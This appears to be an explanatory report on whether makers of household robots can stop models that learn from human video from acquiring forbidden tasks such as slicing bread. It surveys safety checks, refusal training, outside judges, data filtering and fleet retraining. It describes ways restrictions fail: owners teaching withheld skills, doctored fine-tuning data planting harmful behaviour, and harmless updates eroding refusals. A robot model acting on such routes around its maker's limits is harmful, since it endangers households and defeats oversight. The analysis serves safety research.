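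An independent comparison gives more reason for caution about how well these methods work. In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested methods for learning from human video on ten tabletop tasks, mainly in simulation. They did not include *HOST* or Zero-WAM. The best models were versions of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, that the researchers had adapted to accept video. These models closed a drawer almost every time, but their success rate never exceeded 25% on tasks with several steps, such as emptying a basket. One of them pressed a toaster button in 88% of attempts on a clear table, but in only 27% when the table held clutter that had been absent from training. The models had trained on all of these tasks, so a new task would presumably be harder still.

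Vid2Robot, an earlier method for learning from one video, did not exceed 30% on any of the ten tasks. This makes the poor results of earlier methods in the *HOST* tests more believable, even though the *HOST* researchers had to build their own version of Vid2Robot.

*WAM-TTT* (2026) falls between learning in context and changing the model. Its main model stays frozen, but before the task the robot adjusts a small set of "fast weights" by practising predicting how unlabelled human videos continue. This practice doesn't require anyone to provide robot commands. The researchers tested the robot on nine tasks in homes where it had never worked, giving partial credit for completing some of the steps. It averaged 46%, against 33% for the same main model without any human video. A version that put the videos in the context instead averaged 7%. The researchers suggest that their main model had not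 trained enough on using videos in this way.

As with a demonstration memory, comparing the main model with the factory copy would not reveal a task learned this way, so an inspector would also have to check the fast weights.

### A memory that checks for resemblance

The robot in *HOST* keeps each video in a demonstration memory, together with its instruction and a picture of the scene at the start. When the owner makes a request, the robot scores every stored video:

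$$s_i = \omega \cos(e_q^{\text{text}}, e_i^{\text{text}}) + (1-\omega)\cos(e_q^{\text{img}}, e_i^{\text{img}})$$

Each $e$ is a list of numbers that represents an instruction or a picture. The subscript $q$ marks the current request and $i$ marks a stored video. The cosine measures how similar two lists are, with a maximum of 1, and $\omega$ sets how much the words count compared with the scene. The robot uses the video with the highest score if that score is above a threshold $\delta$. In the tests, stored videos worked about as well as fresh ones.

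Suppose that $\omega$ is 0.5, $\delta$ is 0.8, and the owner says "slice the bread". A stored video of slicing might score 0.95 for the words and 0.85 for the scene, which averages 0.90, so the robot uses it. A video of somebody at the same counter putting the bread away might score 0.70 and 0.86. That averages 0.78, just below the threshold, so the robot doesn't use it. If the threshold were a little lower and the memory held no slicing video, the robot would put the bread away.

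The opposite mistake is more worrying. If its owner asks it to put the bread away, the robot could pick up a knife because the closest match in its memory is a video of slicing. The researchers found a wide range of thresholds at which the robot reliably recognised both old and new tasks. But kitchen chores often differ only slightly in their words and scenes, and the researchers warn that the score may fail to separate such tasks as the memory grows.

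None of the steps described for *HOST* checks whether the robot is allowed to do the task. The model estimates progress, predicts images and chooses movements in the same way for any video. The memory accepts every demonstration, and its threshold applies only to similarity. If nothing in the memory is similar enough to the task, the robot requests a new human video. A kitchen robot built this way that was forbidden to slice, and had no similar demonstration in memory, would respond to a slicing request by asking its owner for a video of it. A maker could control what enters the memory, but would have to do so from outside the system described here.

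### Safety checks that leave the task open

Some systems do include safety checks. In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot watches a person do a household task once, such as putting food in an oven, and then works out how to do it with its own arm. Software splits the video into segments that each show one change, such as a drawer being opened. For each segment, it records what changed and how the person moved.

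The robot then tries movements close to the person's. Before each one, a set of learned functions predicts whether the movement will lead to an unsafe state, which the researchers define as follows:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \max_i \mathcal{I}_i(s)$$

Each $\mathcal{I}_i$ equals 1 if one kind of failure occurs in state $s$, and 0 otherwise, so a single failure makes the state unsafe. The researchers trained the prediction functions in simulation, where crashes do no damage. If every movement the robot considers looks unsafe, it reverses its last movement and tries another. If that keeps failing, it goes back further and changes its grip. Adapting took about 15 minutes for each segment that involved handling something.

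A human monitor judged 14.2% of the robot's actions unsafe when it explored without the checks, and 0.6% when it explored with them. The robot tried each of seven tasks five times and completed every task at least twice. When it copied the person's movements directly, it never completed any of them.

The list of failures covers collisions of the arm or base, joints reaching their limits, excessive force, a lost grip and dropped objects. A robot that holds the knife firmly, presses gently and avoids the fruit bowl triggers none of them. The checks could even make the robot better at forbidden slicing, since they help it avoid mistakes that would end the attempt.

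Bahety and colleagues note that their method can include other kinds of failure. A maker could count a blade touching anything as a failure, which would turn the checks into a safety filter for knives. But someone would have to anticipate that failure and simulate it.

### Teaching a robot and living with one

In all the *HOST* tests, someone deliberately taught the robot by choosing a task, recording it from beginning to end and supplying the video. The owner who makes breakfast in front of her robot does none of this. The researchers suggest that a household robot could nevertheless learn continually from the people it lives with, and a factory robot from nearby workers. To do so, the robot would have to pick out separate tasks in continuous footage, decide what to keep, cope with whatever view it had, and have some reason to act on what it saw.

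A robot can already find tasks in a long video when it has a request to guide it. In *R+X* (Papagiannis, Di Palo and colleagues, 2024), a person wore a camera on their chest while doing everyday tasks in many rooms, producing one long, unlabelled video. When the robot later received a command, a model that handles both video and text searched the recording for every clip of that task. The search also worked for indirect requests, such as finding clips of the person picking up a phone when asked for "something to call my mom". Software then extracted the path of the person's hand from the clips, and a standard language model used those examples to predict a path for the robot. Over ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, the robot succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 55% for the better of two models fine-tuned on the same footage.

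Neither the search nor the prediction involved training on robot data, so the robot had no learned policy that a maker could have left a skill out of. If such a system can follow the path of a hand holding a knife, it can do so whichever chores the maker chose to record.

Which parts of a recording to keep is less settled. Papagiannis and colleagues kept every frame that showed a person's hands, which postpones the decision until someone makes a request. This is simple and effective, but it also preserves every dangerous or careless thing the person did. *MoCaP* (2026) extracts less from recordings of daily life, keeping only where objects are and where the person stood before reaching for them. A mobile robot can use this to find the bread and approach it from the right side, but not to learn how to slice it.

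A different point of view need not prevent a robot from learning from a video. The robot in SafeMimic watched people through the camera on its own head and converted their movements to its own position. Zhou and colleagues included both first-person and third-person videos in their training data, along with changes of room, object and layout. But a kitchen robot does not choose its view. If the owner stands with her back to it, her body hides the knife and the loaf, and no conversion can restore what the camera missed. Continuous footage from a robot doing chores would contain many bad views, but also a few hundred chances a year at a good one.

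After a robot has passively recorded for months, its owner can prompt it to act just by asking for bread. A robot might also act without being asked. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) describes how a model can turn a video of a person into rules that link a trigger to an action. For example, when the person is busy with the cereal, the robot fetches the milk. The model goes through each object the person picked up and moved, and looks for ways the robot could have taken over.

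The framework does not allow the model to invent a rule for an action that the person never performed in the video. This keeps the robot from doing unexpected things, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a maker's restriction. The owner slices bread every morning, so if somebody extended the method from moving objects to using tools, slicing would be among the first actions the model could write a rule for.

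Each part of passive learning therefore has at least a partial solution, and a command can replace the hardest part. Nobody appears to have combined these solutions in one robot that watches a household through its own cameras for months and then performs a task its maker withheld. The robot could also learn from footage through retraining, which does not require finding a clip when a request is made.

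### What a video leaves out

*HOST* tested only one pair of arms, so how well its system would work on a very different body is unknown. The general approach is not tied to that robot, since *WAM-TTT* used three, including a humanoid. But *WAM-TTT* also required 2,286 paired recordings of people and robots, so a maker cannot just install such a system on any machine and start showing it videos.

A more basic limit is that a camera does not record contact forces. *HOST* suggests recording them with sensors such as tactile gloves. *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026) already includes the changing contact forces in the demonstration given to the robot, so the robot can aim to reproduce the physical interaction as well as the path. However, people don't normally wear such sensors during everyday tasks. A robot that learns only by watching them would have to learn how hard to press in some other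 way, such as by practicing scrubbing pans. Without that knowledge, it would probably slice badly, but it could still pick up a knife and start cutting.

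## Learning from human video by retraining the model

The maker could also collect the breakfast recordings and retrain the model on them. Retraining takes longer than showing a robot a video, but afterwards every robot that runs the retrained model can attempt the task without being shown a video.

### Turning one clip into training data

Suppose a ten-second clip shows the owner steadying a loaf with her left hand and sawing with her right until a slice falls over. The clip contains no robot commands, so the maker needs a substitute for them.

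The most direct solution is to treat her hands as grippers. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded people through cameras worn on their heads. Software reconstructed the camera's movement and located points on both hands in 3D. It then used the palm, middle finger and ring finger to calculate each hand's position and tilt, in the same form as a gripper's. The researchers also added a written description of each step. For the bread, the right hand's movements would be roughly 12 cm forward and 12 cm back, slightly lower each time.

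A head-worn camera moves whenever the head does, so the software has to correct for that. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EGOWAM*, use this formula:

$$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\, T_{t+i}\, p_{t+i}$$

Here $p_{t+i}$ is the hand's position and tilt in the camera's view $i$ steps after moment $t$, and $T_{t+i}$ is the camera's position and tilt at that moment. Multiplying by $T_t^{-1}$ converts the result to the camera's view at moment $t$. If the owner leans 5 cm towards the board while pushing the knife 12 cm forward, her hand moves only 7 cm in the camera's view, and the formula adds back the other 5 cm.

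Kareer and colleagues did not label when a hand opened or closed, because this is hard to judge from video. Their model learned to work its gripper from robot recordings alone. With this method, the kitchen robot would learn the path of the knife from the clip, but not how to grip the handle, which it already learned from loading the dishwasher.

Another method infers a "latent action", a short code for whatever changed between two frames, without tracking hands. One network compresses the change between a frame where the knife rests on the crust and a later one where it is halfway down. A second network rebuilds the later frame from the earlier one and the code, so the code must describe the change. The policy learns to predict these codes, and a smaller set of robot recordings links them to commands for the arm. The code can also capture irrelevant changes, such as toast popping up in the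 background.

Engineers can also train the model to predict the future scene. According to The Robot Report, NEO derives its movements from such predictions while it runs, much as *HOST* does. *EGOWAM* uses prediction only during training. One network learns to produce both the action and the future scene, and the researchers remove the prediction part before the robot runs. This network would learn from the slicing clip that a slice comes away after several strokes, whatever kind of hand holds the knife.

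### What human video adds

Kareer and colleagues tested four situations, each with a new element that appeared only in the human video. They fine-tuned one version of π0.5 on robot recordings of a similar task, and another on an equal mix of those recordings and three to five hours of human video.

| New element | Robot recordings only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
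| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table of new kinds of object | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg test is the closest to a withheld task. The robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it ignored their colour. The video supplied a rule for using movements the robot already had.

The benefit of human video depended on how varied the model's pretraining was. Human video did not help a model with no robot pretraining, or one pretrained on a quarter of the usual variety of tasks and scenes. It helped when pretraining was more varied, and helped more when pretraining also included other kinds of robot. The internal representations of human and robot recordings formed separate groups in the weakly trained models but overlapped in the broadly trained ones.

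Broader pretraining made the robot much better at learning from people how to sort eggs, but did not teach it to sort them on its own. As with *HOST*, training on permitted tasks could therefore make a forbidden one easier to teach.

Copying human movements can also make a robot perform worse. *EGOWAM* compared training methods across 1,800 attempts by a two-armed robot at placing a cup on a saucer, folding a T-shirt and bagging groceries. A model that learned to copy hand movements from natural video did worse on the cup and the T-shirt than one trained only on robot data. People tended to hold the cup sideways, but the gripper had to take it from the front, so the model produced movements the arm could not carry out. Copying helped with the groceries, where people and robots move alike. It also helped with the cup once the demonstrators imitated the robot's viewpoint and grasp.

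Training the model to predict the future scene made the same natural video useful, but the benefit depended on what the model predicted. Predicting pixels helped little. Predicting more abstract image features improved performance with new objects and scenes by up to four times, and predicting how points move in three dimensions improved performance in familiar conditions by 20–30%.

The researchers say that learning an entirely new movement from human data remains "out of reach" for their method. A model trained to fold T-shirts could not learn from people how to fold shorts. This is some reassurance, because sawing would be a new movement for the kitchen robot. But each policy handled a single task and was trained on only 300 to 360 robot demonstrations, so a model with much broader pretraining might do better. *HOST* had some success with skills missing from its training data, though it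 learned them in context.

Even a small amount of human video can affect a robot's performance. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026), in *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, fine-tuned π0.5 on five hours of robot recordings, with or without five hours of human video. In unfamiliar scenes, adding the human video raised success from 20% to 40% at putting objects in a container and from 30% to 45% at placing a cup on a saucer. In familiar scenes, it lowered success by 10 percentage points on both tasks. The researchers had placed the robot's camera to match the view from a person's head, and an accidental bump to its mount spoiled the results for a while.

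Large amounts of human video bring only modest gains. In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. A VLA's error in predicting how a real robot's wrists would move through space fell by 20%, but its errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not consistently improve. After further training on a simulated robot, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%. That is 13 more successes in 240 attempts, which could be chance, although a second type of model improved by a similar amount.

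If slicing followed this pattern, a robot trained on breakfast footage would learn the large back-and-forth movement well before it learned to angle the blade or hold the loaf. That movement is enough to break a rule against moving a blade near people.

All four studies used cameras worn by the person doing the task, so they do not show how much a model could learn from a household robot's more distant view.

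### From one kitchen to every robot

Some makers confirm that they collect training data from working robots, but their documents leave out much of what an owner would want to know. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a 1X FAQ saying that data from "real world tasks" helps build NEO's base intelligence and that owners can opt out. A company announcement, AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, says that NEO's model improves partly through data the robot collects itself. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers its website and customer contacts and does not mention footage from robots. It is therefore unclear whether data from "real world tasks" would include a person slicing bread while NEO puts away plates.

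Figure says that a larger fleet of robots generates more data for Helix, its VLA. It had built more than 350 of its latest humanoid robots when it described its production line. The robots have a fast wireless link so that the fleet can upload terabytes of data for "continuous learning", and Figure can send new behaviours to the entire fleet at once in a software update. Figure uses some of these robots for its own research and data collection, and does not say how much of the data comes from customers' homes.

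Figure also collects video of people directly. In *Project Go-Big*, it announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, to build a large collection of training video. The company reports that its robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from first-person human video alone. Learning to walk around a room this way is much easier than learning to use a knife.

Not every maker collects such data by default. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* excludes images, audio and detailed 3D scans from the performance data that its four-legged robot reports. The company receives them only if the customer deliberately sends them.

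None of these documents says how often the company retrains its model. In research systems, the retraining cycle can be short. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed AgiBot robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. The robots shared one policy, which the researchers updated with the fleet's experience and sent back to the robots. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of operation.

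*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) shows more directly that one robot's experience can help another. When a robot fails, the system takes about three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt. It searches the fleet's successful recordings for similar moments and trains more heavily on those. With 96 robots contributing, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The two robots used in the test had collected none of the training data.

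Both systems learned mainly from robots' own attempts at assigned tasks, rather than from watching people at home. But they show that a fleet can share what it learns, and it could share a skill learned from human video the same way. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators label each attempt only as a success or a failure. If a kitchen robot in such a system cut a slice cleanly, the recording would count as a success to imitate unless someone also checked whether the task was allowed.

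### Deleting the lesson and inspecting the data

After retraining, deleting a clip does not remove what the robots learned from it, as deleting a stored video would, because the clip's effect is spread through the weights of every updated robot. To remove that effect, the maker could restore the previous version, which would also discard everything else learned in the update, or train again without the clip.

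On the other hand, the maker controls retraining, whereas it may never see a video that an owner shows her own robot. The company chooses the recordings, can inspect them and can test the new model before release. It therefore has a good opportunity to enforce the restriction, but it is also responsible for what the update teaches. Even households that opted out of sharing data could receive the restricted skill.

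### What a filter would have to recognise

The obvious precaution is to remove bread slicing from the footage before training, just as developers of language models filter their training data. But a few seconds of slicing in a long kitchen recording are harder to find than a paragraph about knives.

A filter that removed every clip with a knife would also remove the clips that teach the robot to load knives into the dishwasher, so it has to recognise what the person is doing with the knife. The loaf or the owner's back may hide the blade, in which case the best evidence is that the loaf has been sliced. The same arm movement also appears when the owner cuts a cake, a cardboard box or a piece of wood. *EgoStudy* found that the wrist's movement through space transfers best, so a filter that looked only for bread could leave in much of the relevant training data.

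Existing filters mostly select for video quality. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours of raw human video and kept roughly a tenth. They removed clips with unusable images, poor hand tracking or faulty camera paths, and divided the rest into complete actions. A filter like this would discard footage from the mornings when the owner stood in the way and keep the clearest examples of slicing.

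A maker could do better by searching the clips' captions for cutting before training. In *EgoStudy*, a model that handles images and text wrote a detailed description of each clip, and these descriptions improved learning compared with captions of only a verb and an object. But the search would miss a clip of cutting described only as "making breakfast."

Even a filter that misses very little in each household could let through a useful amount of human video across a fleet. Suppose 10,000 homes have robots, and in one home in ten someone slices bread in front of the robot for a minute on 300 mornings a year. That makes 5,000 hours of slicing a year. A filter that caught 99.9% of it would miss five hours, as much human video as Kareer and colleagues used for egg sorting. Their video was far more useful per hour, because people recorded it for training and kept their hands in view, and it made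 up half the training mix. The leaked clips would be a tiny part of a much larger collection.

A blunter alternative would be to blur the people in the training footage. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports that 1X can blur people so that a remote operator does not see them. Doing the same to training footage would prevent hand tracking, but it would also stop the robot from learning permitted chores that way. A model that predicts future scenes could still learn from the loaf turning into slices.

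People may also record some footage deliberately to influence the model. Li and colleagues describe attacks on services that fine-tune a VLA with a customer's data. The customer submits doctored recordings and can plant a harmful behaviour without access to all the weights. An owner who wanted sliced bread could try something similar by clearly demonstrating the slicing on camera, though everyone else's clips would dilute the effect of hers.

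### What retraining can wear away

Even if the filter works perfectly and the new footage shows only towels, the update could still weaken a restriction, because training a model on one thing often damages other things it has learned. Fine-tuning did this in the *HOST* comparison, and Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in several models in *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*. They fine-tuned π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, on one simulated task, which raised its success on that task from 25% to 90% but lowered its average success on other tasks from 49% to 9%. For π0.5, the same procedure cut success on other tasks from 77% to 23%.

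Their remedy is to give less weight to demonstrations that the model finds very unfamiliar, since these cause the largest changes:

$$\mathcal{J} = \operatorname{sg}\!\left[e^{-L/\tau}\right] L$$

$L$ is the model's error on a demonstration, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method reduces the weight of demonstrations with high error. The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the bracketed part as a constant. With $\tau = 1$, a demonstration with an error of 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with an error of 3 keeps 5%. Harder demonstrations gain influence as the model improves. With this method, π0 learned the new task equally well and kept a 34% success rate on the other tasks, while π0.5 kept 43%.

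The losses were much smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning, but still large. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also slows the learning of fundamentally new movements. This is a small side benefit for a maker worried about its robot learning to saw, but it only delays the learning.

Not all researchers find such severe forgetting. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Liu and others whose title calls pretrained VLAs "surprisingly resistant to forgetting". How much a model forgets probably depends heavily on how narrow the new data is and whether old examples are mixed in.

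A trained refusal may be more fragile than a physical skill, because it depends on the robot responding to its instructions. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) fine-tuned a VLA on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube. The model then followed instructions less well and relied more on what it saw. Rehearsing its earlier behaviour reduced this decline. A robot that reacts to a loaf and a knife instead of the words might start cutting when asked to put the bread away.

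Robot training can also damage the general knowledge a model might need to refuse a request. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) took a model that handles images and text and trained it only on robot data. The model's score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score far higher because the questions have yes-or-no answers, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than lost the ability to recognize objects. Mixing in an equal amount of general question-and-answer data did not prevent the decline.

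Refusal training works on robots, at least at first. *HazardArena* (2026) tested π0 on a real arm with safe or hazardous instructions, such as handing something to a baby. Adding examples of refusal to the training data cut hazardous completions from 39.6% to 0.4% without reducing success on the safe tasks. The researchers warn that a low completion rate does not prove that the model is refusing because it understands the hazard.

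Nobody appears to have taken a VLA with safety training like this, fine-tuned it on something harmless and measured how much of the safety training survived. *SafeAdapt* (2026) comes nearest, using small simulated worlds. In one of them, Frozen Lake, a program crosses a grid without falling into holes. After ordinary training on a new task, the program sometimes made unsafe choices in some critical positions of the old one. The paper's own method, which restricts how training can change the program, preserved all the safe choices there. It would be far harder to do the same for every kitchen scene that contains a knife, because the grid has only a short list of positions to protect.

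Research on language models gives more reason for concern. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning a chat model on entirely harmless examples typically makes it much more likely to answer harmful requests, and 100 examples are sometimes enough to produce nearly the full effect. A VLA produces movements instead of sentences, so the size of the effect may differ. But a household fleet's footage would supply far more than 100 examples of harmless chores for every update.

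A maker therefore cannot rely on a safety test of last month's model. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) similarly argues that methods for keeping a robot safe while it learns offer guarantees that depend on assumptions, which may fail after an update or a change in the surroundings. If the kitchen robot learned to refuse to slice bread before it was sold, the maker would have to check that it still refuses after every update, including updates about towels.

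## Forbidden tasks that need only permitted skills

Even if the maker's filter removes every clip of slicing and no owner ever films herself cutting bread, the kitchen robot may still be able to put a phone on a lit burner. It would need no further teaching, because it has already learned to put a pan there.

The argument behind this example has three premises:

1. Many forbidden tasks use the same movements as permitted ones.
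2. A robot that learns the permitted task gains those movements.
3. It can then make them in a forbidden setting too, because nothing in its training ties them to the permitted one.

If all three are true, withholding demonstrations of a forbidden task need not withhold the ability to do it. (A similar worry applies to language models, which may be able to rebuild deleted knowledge from related facts.)

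In this argument, a movement is a path, a grip and some amount of force, while its meaning in a scene depends on what the object is, who is nearby and what is switched on. Tipping a jug over a mug is the same movement whether the jug holds water or drain cleaner, and a policy can learn to do it well without learning to tell the two situations apart.

### The same movement in two scenes

*HazardArena* tests this directly, in simulation and on a real robot arm. It pairs scenes that have the same layout, starting positions and kind of movement but differ in how dangerous they are. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stove in the other. In another pair, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket.

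The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations, 100 for each of ten safe tasks, with no hazardous instructions. They then asked each model to do the safe and hazardous versions of every task, with about 150 attempts at each.

They recorded how far the robot got in each trial. An "attempt" means the gripper came within 10 cm of the relevant object. A "commit" means the gripper or the object reached a position, such as just above the stove, from which harm would follow if the robot carried on. "Success" means the robot finished the task, which in a hazardous scene means it carried out the hazardous action. The commit measure matters because a robot that drops the power bank beside the burner has failed to finish the task but has not refused it.

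Practice at safe tasks also made π0 better at hazardous ones. Its success rate on the safe version of the stove task rose from 4% early in training to 45% at the end, when it completed the hazardous version 46% of the time. Its success rate also rose from 0% to 34% at dropping something harmful into a drinking glass, and from 1% to 31% at pouring a flammable liquid near a heat source.

Averaging the ten pairs at the end of training gives these results:

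| Model | Completed safe tasks | Completed hazardous tasks | Committed to hazardous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, and each did nearly as well at the hazardous tasks as at the safe ones. If training had taught the movements only as part of the permitted tasks, scores would have risen in the safe column alone. Under the budget definition, π0's capability at the hazardous tasks averaged about a third when it was given only an instruction.

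The exception was a microwave task. π0 committed to the safe version in 35% of attempts, but to microwaving an egg in only 11%. For NORA the figures were 48% and 8%. The models might have learned something about eggs and microwaves from their earlier training on pictures and text. But VLA-Adapter showed almost no difference, so the egg may just have been hard for some of the models to pick up.

These results strongly support the second and third premises for simple movements. They are weaker evidence that many forbidden tasks share movements with permitted ones, because the researchers chose pairs of tasks that did. Their full list of 51 hazards gives a rough idea of how common this overlap is. Nearly all of the hazards involve only picking something up and putting it somewhere, inserting something, pouring something or pointing a camera. A few, such as cutting a live wire, need other movements.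 However, the researchers built the list around those four kinds of movement, so it would tend to leave out hazards that need more unusual skills.

The pattern also appeared on the real arm. Before refusal training, π0 had a 39.6% rate of hazardous completions, though it had seen only safe demonstrations. The researchers used a soft mannequin for the baby, a disconnected power strip and an unlit cigarette, so the scenes looked dangerous but were safe.

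### Teaching the difference

If the policy fails because it ignores what its movements mean, an obvious remedy is to teach it their meaning. The refusal training in *HazardArena* used software-generated recordings in which the arm received a hazardous instruction, began the harmless part of the task, approached the work area and returned to its resting position before the point of commitment. The researchers mixed these recordings in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations.

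This training cut hazardous completions on the real arm to 0.4%. But the refusals came from the same scenario designs as the tests, so the result does not show how the robot would respond to a hazard that nobody had listed. The researchers also found that the training degraded into surface pattern matching when the safe and hazardous versions looked or sounded alike. A robot might learn to stop at the word "baby" without learning why it is dangerous to hand a baby a knife.

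Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on a larger scale in *RoboShackles*. They added hazards, such as a knife near a person's hand, to pictures from real robot recordings and told 13 models to do something harmful. Ten of the models produced a movement every time. This shows that the models had little tendency to stop, but not that they could have carried out the harm, because the test counted almost any movement as unsafe, including one in the wrong direction.

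Training one of the models, WoG, to stay still in hazardous scenes cut its unsafe rate from 98.9% to 9.7%. The trained model did best where the hazard was easiest to see. Its unsafe rate was 0.5% when a dangerous tool threatened a visible hand, but 18% when an object was about to fall off a table. The training also lowered its average success on one set of ordinary simulated tasks from 74% to 64%.

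Even the 9.7% may make the model look better than it is. All the hazardous training pictures were edited with software, while the safe ones were unedited, and the hazardous test pictures were edited in the same way. The model could have learned partly to recognise edited pictures. Testing it on edited but harmless scenes would help settle this.

*HazardArena* also tested an outside judge, which leaves the policy unchanged. A separate model, Qwen3-VL-32B, received the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned action, and decided whether to allow the action. If it did not, the arm held still. Each decision took about three seconds, so the researchers ran the judge at the start and then roughly every 20 steps, using its latest decision in between.

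| What the judge received | Hazardous tasks blocked | Safe tasks blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Words and image | 83% | 14% |
| Words only | 92% | 25% |
| Image only | 24% | 13% |

The judge caught hazards mostly from the words, while the image helped it avoid blocking safe tasks. This is a weakness for a robot that learns by watching. An instruction such as "Do the bread the way I do it" doesn't mention a knife, so the judge would have to infer the danger from the picture and the description of the planned action.

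The judge also missed every hazard in one category. It always let the robot throw away gold rings and identity cards, apparently because nobody would get hurt. It blocked safe tasks most often in scenes with fire. Rules that the researchers wrote by hand for their own scenes stopped every hazard, but the researchers knew in advance which objects and places to name.

### A clumsy robot can look safe

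A robot that rarely manages to touch anything will break few rules, which can mislead its maker about what training has done. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated clumsiness from safety in 200 simulated household tasks, each with a goal and a separate safety rule. For example, the robot had to close a jar before lifting it, or open a drawer without knocking anything over. Software checked the rule at every step using the simulation's physical state.

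The researchers compared three models before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations that all obeyed the rules. They counted a robot as engaged once its arm touched an object that mattered to the task. The overall violation rate is then a product:

$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

The last term is the chance of a violation in a run where the robot engages. The figures below are rounded.

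| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41% × 54% = 22% | 84% × 21% = 18% |
| π0 | 56% × 30% = 17% | 96% × 25% = 24% |
| SmolVLA | 33% × 51% = 17% | 89% × 42% = 37% |

In runs where the robot touched something, the violation rate fell for all three models. Total violations still rose for π0 and SmolVLA because they touched something in many more runs. π0 did so in 96% of runs, up from 56%. Its violation rate in those runs fell from 30% to 25%, but it would have had to fall to about 17% to keep total violations steady.

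In half to four-fifths of the runs that counted as safe before fine-tuning, the robot never touched a relevant object. Testing only the original model might therefore mislead a maker into thinking it was fairly safe. A maker who looked only at the totals might also wrongly conclude that the demonstrations had made π0 more careless.

*ManiGuard* concerns rules that a robot can break while doing a permitted chore, and better handling helps the robot follow them. But when the task itself is forbidden, such as putting a phone on the stove, a firmer grip and more accurate placement only make harm more likely. Training on similar chores makes the robot more likely both to attempt the forbidden task and to complete it.

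Telling the robot the rule did not reliably help either. When Peng and colleagues included the rule in plain language during training and testing, the share of π0.5's engaged runs that stayed safe rose from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% on tasks that involved stacking objects in order.

The jar rule also shows how a harmful event can consist entirely of approved movements. The chore requires the robot to close the jar and lift it, but lifting the jar before closing it breaks the rule. Someone who reviewed each movement separately would find nothing wrong.

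### A short list of skills and a long list of tasks

This problem is easier to see in robots that have an explicit list of skills and a general model that decides how to combine them. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT Astra to direct a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen where the robot had never worked. The robot had five skills: picking up an object, placing it, opening a drawer, picking something out of an open drawer and walking to a location.

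The robot first explored the room, and the model used the recordings to build a three-dimensional replica. The robot then received ordinary requests. In one demonstration, it gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. In another, a person said, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of sight, so the model used images from the exploration to find the right drawer. The robot opened the drawer, took out the medicine, handed it over and then threw away a carton.

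Fetching medicine was not one of the five skills, and the researchers did no further policy training for the kitchen or the tasks. The demonstrations do not establish how reliable the system is, but they show that approving a set of skills is very different from approving the tasks a robot can build from them. If this robot can bring medicine to an adult who asked for it, it could use the same skills to bring medicine to a toddler.

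A maker could not review every combination of permitted skills in advance. A kitchen with 30 movable objects and 10 places to put them allows 300 pick-and-place actions, and roughly 27 million sequences of three actions. Almost all of these sequences are harmless or pointless, but the list of skills doesn't show which ones are dangerous.

*HumanCLAW* (2026), which also has a general model choose from a fixed set of skills, writes each decision as follows:

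$$\langle s_t, c_t \rangle = H(p, o_t, h_t)$$

The model receives a goal such as "find a sofa and sit on it", the current camera image and a written history. It returns a skill from the fixed set and a parameter that fills in the details. A skill gate that checks only the skill would approve "place" without checking where the robot puts the object.

The maker could also have the gate check the target. But blocking every placement on the stove would also stop the robot from putting a pan there, so the gate would have to assess the whole scene, including what the robot is holding and whether the burner is on. The general model might also refuse a dangerous request by itself, but the restriction would then depend on that model's training and might change if the maker switched models.

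*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) presents a theorem about AI systems in general. It states that two systems can each be unable to reach a forbidden goal alone but able to reach it when combined. The paper represents abilities as points and adds a rule for each set of abilities that together enable another. To find everything a system can do, one starts with the abilities it has, adds all those they enable, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose one robot can open the medicine drawer and another can pack a child's lunchbox. Neither can pack pills in the lunch by itself, but a robot with both abilities can.

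Spera acknowledges that the example behind the proof is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. In practice, checking parts separately guarantees nothing about the whole. Steps that need more than one ability at once are also common in software, appearing in about 43% of 900 recorded tasks that used several software tools.

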